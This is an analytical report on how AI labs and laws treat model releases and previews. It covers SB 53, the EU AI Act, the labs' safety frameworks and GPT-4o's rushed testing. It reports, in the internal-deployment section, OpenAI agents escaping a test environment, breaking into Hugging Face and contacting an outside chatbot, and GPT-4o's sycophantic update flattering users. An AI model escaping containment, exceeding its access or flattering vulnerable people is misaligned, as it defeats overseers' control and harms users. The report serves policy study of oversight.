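Google had promised to publish safety tests for its most powerful models, a promise nobody had made for OpenClaw. But in March 2025 it released one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card, explaining that the release was only "experimental". Google's promise was voluntary, but California and the European Union now have laws that impose duties when a model is released, so it matters whether a preview counts as a release under those laws.

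### Five weeks without test results

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March. Anyone could use it for free, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Within days Google had rolled out the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

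On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that a safety report was "forthcoming" and that the company had tested the model before release (*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch why there was no model card yet. According to TIME, she said Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and would publish the card when the model went into production.

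This release doesn't seem limited. UBS estimated that ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users. Google offered an experimental model to several times as many people in about a week, because those people were already using Gemini.

The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then Google was calling the model a "preview". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes the card as a six-page document with few safety results. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific tests and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level.

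Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the sparse first model card. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and withheld the results until the full release. The second explanation fits Doshi's account better and is less worrying. But outsiders could not tell which was true, and a model card is supposed to give them enough information that they don't have to guess.

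### The parliamentarians' complaint

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, they asked Google to accept that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed", to give a timetable for future safety reports and to name outside testers.

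Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson said that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). However, Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the release on 25 March. The institute's findings could have affected later versions, but not the decision to open the model to the public.

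In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Google and other companies promised to assess risks "before deploying" a model and to report its capabilities and limitations publicly. The text sets no deadline for the public report and does not define deployment. The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". If Google had finished its own tests by 25 March, it could reasonably claim to have kept its promise to assess risks before deployment.

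Google's position was weaker on another promise, to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. When journalists asked whether the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google didn't answer for months. It still had a partial defence, because the text does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. PauseAI also distinguished between the two promises, accusing Google of violating the "spirit" of the one on risk assessment but of explicitly violating the one on outsiders.

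The parliamentarians would have had a better argument about the late model card if they had cited an older pledge. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than existing ones, and Nolan and Kahn think this almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. An experimental model that anyone can use is still public, although the pledge set no deadline for publishing the reports, which leaves some room for delay.

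### Deep research and other late reports

OpenAI had done much the same a month earlier. In February 2025 it launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers who paid $200 a month. According to TIME, OpenAI published the system card 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI said it had tested the agent rigorously before launch. It would have had difficulty arguing that the release was too early for a report, because customers were already paying to use the agent.

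In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. But as Kahn and Nolan point out, OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety tests. A company can thus avoid a voluntary promise by disputing that it has released a model or that the model is advanced enough, so a law has to define both "release" and "frontier model".

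### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party for use", or for modification, copying or combination with other software. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a model above that threshold counts even if its developer has a better one.

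The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model was above the threshold, a card published after 22 days would have been late. Google would also have had to disclose more about outside testing on the first day, though not necessarily the testers' names.

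SB 53 contains no exception for previews, betas or experiments, but it does exclude making a model available to someone "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". That exclusion clearly covers a red-teaming contractor and probably covers a small group of trusted testers. A company might try to stretch it to cover a public preview by arguing that it wants to learn from users.

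That argument should usually fail, because almost every developer learns from its users and the exception would otherwise cover almost every launch. The word "primary" also gives a court reason to look at what the company was mainly trying to achieve. Google's post about getting Gemini into more people's hands quickly would have weakened a claim that it mainly wanted an evaluation. But the drafters did not specify how many testers are too many, or whether the users' purposes count as well as the developer's, so a preview for 5,000 invited programmers could be a difficult case.

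The report also covers only a narrow set of dangers. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. Bad medical advice given separately to a million people would not count. A developer that publishes the report on time does not need anyone's permission to release the model.

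### The European Union's AI Act

In the EU, the important term is "placing on the market". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines it as "the first making available" of a system or general-purpose model on the EU market. A company makes a model available when it supplies it commercially for others to use or distribute, even "free of charge", so a free preview counts if it is part of the company's business. The act also applies to providers outside the EU, including those launching from California.

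The act has two exemptions that a company might hope to use for a research preview. The first is for models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". "Sole" is stricter than California's "primary", and a chatbot that students use for homework would not qualify. The second covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A company that offers a commercial model to the public can't use this exemption by calling its users testers.

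The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models may pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. These duties began in August 2025, with more time for models already on the market, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Lawmakers postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

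The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan reports that it can evaluate a particular model before release, but most models will still be released without the Commission approving them.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI complies with the Californian and European rules. Its risk assessments cover qualifying models that OpenAI has "deployed externally", plus some internal use, and its statement of scope makes no exception for previews. OpenAI would now find it difficult to argue that a future research preview was not a deployment.

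### New York and China

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been close to a legal test for release, although the developer would have been the first to judge whether a model passed. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, including in how it treats deployment. Bills in Congress could still override some state laws.

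China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service "to the public" in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. This is the clearest of the four tests for a preview because it depends on who can use the service, not on why the company opened it.

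A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. In practice companies complete these before a public launch, so a Chinese chatbot has to pass a review by someone outside the company first. But much of the review concerns political content, and the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot could pass and still give dangerous advice about diving.

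### ChatGPT under today's laws

ChatGPT is a useful test of these laws because OpenAI called it a research preview, made it free and let anyone sign up. GPT-3.5 was almost certainly too small for SB 53 to apply, and OpenAI's 2022 revenue was too low for the company to count as a large developer. The table ignores all such size limits. It also assumes that each law was in force in 2022 and that OpenAI offered ChatGPT in the places each law covers, though it did not offer it in mainland China.

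| Law | Status in December 2026 | What OpenAI would have owed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published transparency report by 30 November 2022, if ChatGPT was a new or substantially modified model |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models; enforceable since August 2026 | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a summary of training data and a risk assessment, probably when developers first got GPT-3.5 |
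| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| China's interim measures | In force since August 2023 | A security assessment and a filing, in practice before launch |

In California, OpenAI could have argued that the exception for evaluation applied, since it said it wanted users' feedback. But it set no limit on the number of users and reportedly wanted to get ahead of Anthropic. The exception would have fitted DALL·E 2's first release, to 200 people, much better. It is unclear how a court would have ruled on the first weeks, but the argument would almost certainly have failed once OpenAI began selling subscriptions on 1 February 2023.

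OpenAI could have based a stronger defence on the words "new" and "substantially modified". Its staff saw ChatGPT as a small addition to GPT-3.5, which is why the internal review was so light. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. OpenAI could have set a standard based on capabilities, found that ChatGPT was hardly more capable than GPT-3.5, and complied with the law without publishing a report.

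The word "first" in the European definition raises the same difficulty. By the November launch, OpenAI had offered the underlying model to developers for more than eight months, so it had arguably placed the model on the market by about March 2022. Most of the documents would have been due then, and the launch would have looked like a new use of an old model.

The AI Act partly makes up for this, because it requires developers to keep assessing systemic risks after release. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to update their risk reports when a model's use changes materially. OpenAI says in its framework that it records why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. A change in users from programmers to the general public seems like such a condition. If OpenAI had recorded that condition in early 2022, somebody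 would have had to reopen the assessment before ChatGPT launched.

Such an assessment would still have focused on severe dangers, which GPT-3.5 hardly posed. The duty most relevant to ordinary users today may be a much simpler one, in force since August 2026, which requires companies in the EU to tell people when they are talking to an AI. OpenAI would have met that requirement on the first day without changing anything.

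### Rules triggered by the number of users

A law can also apply once a system's audience reaches a certain size. This is in some ways the natural approach, because OpenAI's reviewers had misjudged the size of ChatGPT's audience.

The AI Act does this to a limited extent. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to these duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. But the Commission can designate a smaller model based on criteria in Annex XIII, including its number of registered users.

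The annex sets a numerical threshold only for business users. Once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the law presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. Reach is one criterion among several, so the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. Because there is no threshold for ordinary registered users, a free chatbot with 50 million of them might meet the criteria less clearly than a model with 10,000 small firms as customers, which seems the wrong way round for ChatGPT.

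The Digital Services Act sets a fixed threshold for online platforms and search engines of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with this designation, so as of December 2026 it does not yet have to meet them.

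OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to minors, elections, public security and users' mental well-being, among other things. It must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a register of advertisements. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue. These duties cover many of the everyday harms that SB 53 leaves out.

How much of ChatGPT the law covers is in dispute. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but most people also use ChatGPT without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. The law should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT who the candidates are, but perhaps not when they then ask which one to vote for.

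Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) are more hopeful in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They think the chat function could count as one of the service's "related systems", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They acknowledge a less encouraging precedent, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages. Their reading makes practical sense because the same model writes the answers in both cases, but the Commission has yet to show whether it agrees.

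The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform. But the law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Stan argues that OpenAI might then have claimed the same protection for text that its own model had written.

In November 2022, ChatGPT would have fallen outside the Digital Services Act even with 45 million European users. It could not search the web and did not publish users' posts, so it was neither a search engine nor a platform. In 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web, Vermeulen and Lemoine began arguing that it should count as a search engine.

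A threshold based on users also takes effect late by design, because companies report their average over six months. A chatbot that gained 45 million European users in its first month and kept them would reach the threshold after half a year. If it were designated immediately and had the usual four months to comply, the extra duties would begin about ten months after launch. The process took longer for ChatGPT's search function, for which OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to September 2025, nearly three times the threshold. The duties begin more than 15 months after that period ended.

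After that, though, the company must assess the risks of new features before releasing them. X is under investigation over whether it assessed Grok's risks before adding it to a service that was already very large. From January, OpenAI will have the same duty for major changes to ChatGPT's search function, including any it releases as research previews.

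## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now decide on releases

In the United States and Europe, a company can still release most AI models without anyone's permission. The labs decide largely by rules they wrote themselves: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three date from 2023 or 2024 and deal mainly with whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

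A hypothetical release makes the three companies' processes easier to compare. Suppose a lab has trained a model that is better than its predecessor at biology, programming and conversation. The lab wants its staff to use the model first, and then to offer it free to everyone as a research preview.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a person once someone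 connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified what would be adequate.

At OpenAI, any new or updated release needs a review if it could plausibly cross a threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. The rule covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, so calling a model a preview would not exempt it. It also covers major new agents that only staff will use, and old models if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions of their use, for example by adding an important feature.

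OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn the most that an attacker could get out of it. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for slower tests such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

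OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so it can replace a member who objects too often.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 also allows the committee to halt a release that the framework's thresholds would permit. These rights are much stronger than those OpenAI's outside directors had in practice in 2022, when management didn't tell them about ChatGPT.

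The committee gained an expert critic in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the non-profit's board. Christiano once led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce to an acceptable level the risk of losing control of AI.

The framework requires OpenAI to document the advisory group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. It is less clear about how good safeguards must be. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards did not say how sure the company had to be. Without such a standard, two honest reviewers could read the same report and disagree about whether the model had passed.

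### A review before staff use

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

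Internal deployment is risky because the model can then reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. Before staff get access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and replays records of past programming work to see how it would behave. Once staff have access, the company monitors everything the model does.

During research on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise exploited a badly configured service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. The company has built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but deciding to give the order seems to have been the slow part in September.

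OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company needed a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the old framework dated from 2023. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Two weeks after the August announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for cybersecurity.

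Who does the testing is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic used to have the firmest rule of the three. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough from the danger thresholds or already had the stricter safeguards they required.

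Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy. The July update of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the rest went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

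Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, such as filters on dangerous requests and payments to people who report jailbreaks. For the same kind of model, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its product won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too but doesn't guarantee it.

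For the hypothetical preview, much would depend on Anthropic's Risk Reports. The company publishes one every few months on the risks of all its deployed models, so the label "preview" makes little difference. It can also issue an update on a single model between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also covers unreleased models and describes a review before staff get access to a new one. It claims that a model acting against its developer's wishes is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside Anthropic than through customers' use. If so, a review held only at public launch would be too late to address the larger risk.

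Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, jointly decided whether the safeguards were good enough and informed the board. Anthropic describes the new version's governance commitments as similar.

Anthropic's employees and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have ways to object, but none of them is a veto over a release. Employees can report suspected breaches and, since early 2026, make informal inquiries. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes that since April the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings.

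There is a reasonable case for the rewrite. A promise to pause depends on knowing when a model has crossed a threshold, and by February Anthropic found this so hard to judge for automated AI research that its assessments were more subjective than it liked. A company under commercial pressure can usually interpret ambiguous results in a way that lets it carry on. In the new policy, Anthropic is at least open about what it will and won't promise. But waiting for competitors to be careful could take a long time, and the old promise gave employees and outsiders a clear rule to hold Anthropic to.

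Anthropic kept the freedom to pause releases and used it in November 2026, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

Anthropic has also admitted breaking small parts of its own policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well improve the tests, but a lab that writes its own rules can also extend a deadline after missing it.

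### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, in areas such as weapons, hacking and AI research. The company regularly tests its most powerful models and sets an alert threshold below each level to give itself time to prepare. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan for one or more internal councils to approve. If the model reaches the level itself, they must write a safety case.

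Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and its head of responsibility have co-chaired one of those councils, the Responsibility and Safety Council, so it includes people who also run the business. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on the most extreme risks. The framework mentions a third body at Google but doesn't specify which of the three prevails if they disagree.

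The hypothetical preview might have avoided the safety-case rule in early 2025, because Google's February framework required approval of a safety case before a model's general availability. A month later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental". When Google published the third version of the framework in September 2025, it described these reviews as taking place before external launches and extended them to large-scale internal use of models that reach the framework's capability levels for AI research.

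Google also tests for more ordinary harms. A team separate from the developers checks a model against the company's content policies, including those on child abuse, hate speech, dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The team keeps its questions secret so that the developers can't train the model to pass, and it reports the results to the Responsibility and Safety Council to inform the release decision. This kind of check could have caught Bard's advice on diving if the questions had covered diving.

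### The three procedures compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A release or update that might cross a threshold not yet dealt with | A regular report on all deployed models, with updates on single models | Regular tests of the strongest models; a safety case if one reaches a critical level |
| Are previews covered? | Yes, if it is a frontier model | Yes, as deployed models | Yes, as external launches, since September 2025 |
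| Is internal use covered? | Yes, with a review before staff get access | Yes, with a review before staff get access | Only large-scale use of models at the AI-research levels |
| Who has the last word | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils, in no stated order |
| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rules? | Yes, under published conditions | Yes; the strictest measures are only recommendations for the industry | Yes; Google may adopt measures only if others do |

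OpenAI has the most detailed conditions for loosening its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and judge that loosening its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

The last condition gives limited protection, because a company that stays just above its least careful competitor can still end up with very weak safeguards. OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking the clause, since its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The written rules thus allow a comparison similar to the one OpenAI's staff made in 2022, when they asked whether ChatGPT was worse than models already on the market.

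### GPT-4o: about a week of tests

GPT-4o, a model that handled text, images and sound, was the first serious test of OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI announced it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and offered it to both free users and subscribers of ChatGPT. The first version of the Preparedness Framework was then five months old and still had "Beta" in its title.

The *Washington Post* reported that July that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff had squeezed the framework's tests into one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One person told the newspaper that they had basically failed at the process. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the testers had nine days, that some worked 20 hours a day without time to check their results, and that executives had wanted to get ahead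 of Google.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team told the *Post* that the week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI launched the product in May without the new voice features it had demonstrated, which it held back for further work.

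The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. A week could be enough for automated tests that staff have prepared in advance, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. Because the party was already arranged, any tester who found such a result would have had to argue for cancelling the party.

According to the *Journal*, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published in August, almost three months after the launch, rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else. In OpenAI's test, articles by GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive on three of twelve topics. The *Journal* may have been describing the medium rating, or a harsher analysis that OpenAI later revised.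 The published rating allowed OpenAI to release the model, but millions of people had begun using it long before OpenAI published the rating.

Testing time does not seem to have recovered afterwards. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI sometimes gave testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found two months into testing. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated tests. A few days later, it published the second version of its framework, which relies on automated tests partly because the company was releasing models more often.

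### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised absurd business plans and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later wrote that the new version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

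OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

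Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the ratings have 10%, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall (0.9 minus 0.2). If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 minus 0.6), and training then makes flattering answers more common.

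OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

The user trial could hardly have caught the flattery, because it measured users' approval, which had helped to create the flattery. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, which a company would normally take as a good sign.

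Only the expert testers gave OpenAI a reason not to release the update, and their evidence was weak. They were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose good numbers over the testers' vague feeling, which it later called the wrong decision. The choice was understandable, because a company that stopped every update over somebody's unease would release very little. But OpenAI employed these people to notice things its tests did not measure, and it could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what was bothering them.

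OpenAI withdrew the model quickly, and the whole episode lasted less than a week. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as made-up facts, deception and personality problems as reasons to block one. Testers' impressions could block a launch even if the metrics were good. OpenAI also planned tests for sycophancy, an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and clearer announcements. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

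These changes are sensible, and the one on testers' impressions would have reversed the April decision. But OpenAI did not publish a limit on flattery or say who could block a launch if managers disagreed.

### Catastrophe tests and everyday harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably not have stopped the April update to GPT-4o even if everyone had followed it perfectly. The framework applies to small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability, and this one made the model more flattering without making it noticeably better at biology or hacking.

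Nine days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. It argued that the problem needed solutions across society and did not meet its criteria. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, replied that no society could cope with an extremely persuasive AI, and that the point of such a framework is to track dangers early. The old test wouldn't have helped much, though the timing looks bad. It measured whether a model could change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with what they already think.

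OpenAI's criteria exclude everyday harm from the framework. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bing Chat's hostility, Galactica's false science and Bard's bad advice would each have failed at least one of these criteria.

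Ordinary harm can still add up to severe harm. If ChatGPT contributed to one death or grave injury a year for every million of its 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1,200 people a year, and more than 2,000 within two years. Nobody has measured the real rate, which could be much lower or higher. But at that rate, the harm would be spread over so many separate conversations that no capability test would detect it.

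In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. A small change in the model's manner can therefore reach many vulnerable people. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in crisis anyway and some may have got good advice. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and they might well approve of a flattering model.

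There is a good case for keeping the frameworks narrow. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days, but no company could undo a pandemic by restoring an earlier model, so that kind of danger requires strict tests before release. Reviewers who had to examine every possible harm might also pay less attention to the worst ones. The labs don't claim that the frameworks cover everything. Anthropic, for instance, leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

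This defence depends on the company noticing ordinary harm after release. In April 2025 it was OpenAI's users who noticed, because the flattery was so blatant that they posted examples as jokes. A milder version might have pleased people for months. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him over several months and that the company had rushed the model's safety tests in 2024. OpenAI denies responsibility. The lawsuit concerns the version that OpenAI considered normal, because Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update began.

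The labs have begun to close the gap. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release. Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over many interactions, but only if the harm would be severe. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 also lists manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and relies mostly on monitoring after release.

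None of the three frameworks requires a new review only because many more people, or different people, are about to use a model. OpenAI could add this requirement quite easily, since it already reviews an old model again when the conditions of its use change significantly. Under such a rule, ChatGPT's launch in 2022 would have required a new review. Reviewers would still need to know what rate of ordinary harm to accept, which is harder to settle than whether a model can help to build a weapon. The Safety and Security Committee could in principle stop a release because of ordinary harm, since its powers go beyond the framework's thresholds. But OpenAI promised to brief the committee on major releases, and it did not consider the April 2025 update important enough to announce.

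## Restricted previews, withheld models and outside review in 2026

In 2022 OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and let anyone sign up. In April 2026 Anthropic used the same label for Claude Mythos Preview, but only invited organisations could use it. This was a restricted preview, in which chosen organisations get early access because the developer or a government thinks general release is unsafe. Over the next six months OpenAI and Google also limited access to new models, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI abandoned a release because of its own test results.

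### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Project Glasswing* called it a "gated research preview" and reported that it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at programming, since a model that can modify complex software can also find its weak points. It would therefore have been hard to remove the dangerous skill without making the model worse at ordinary work.

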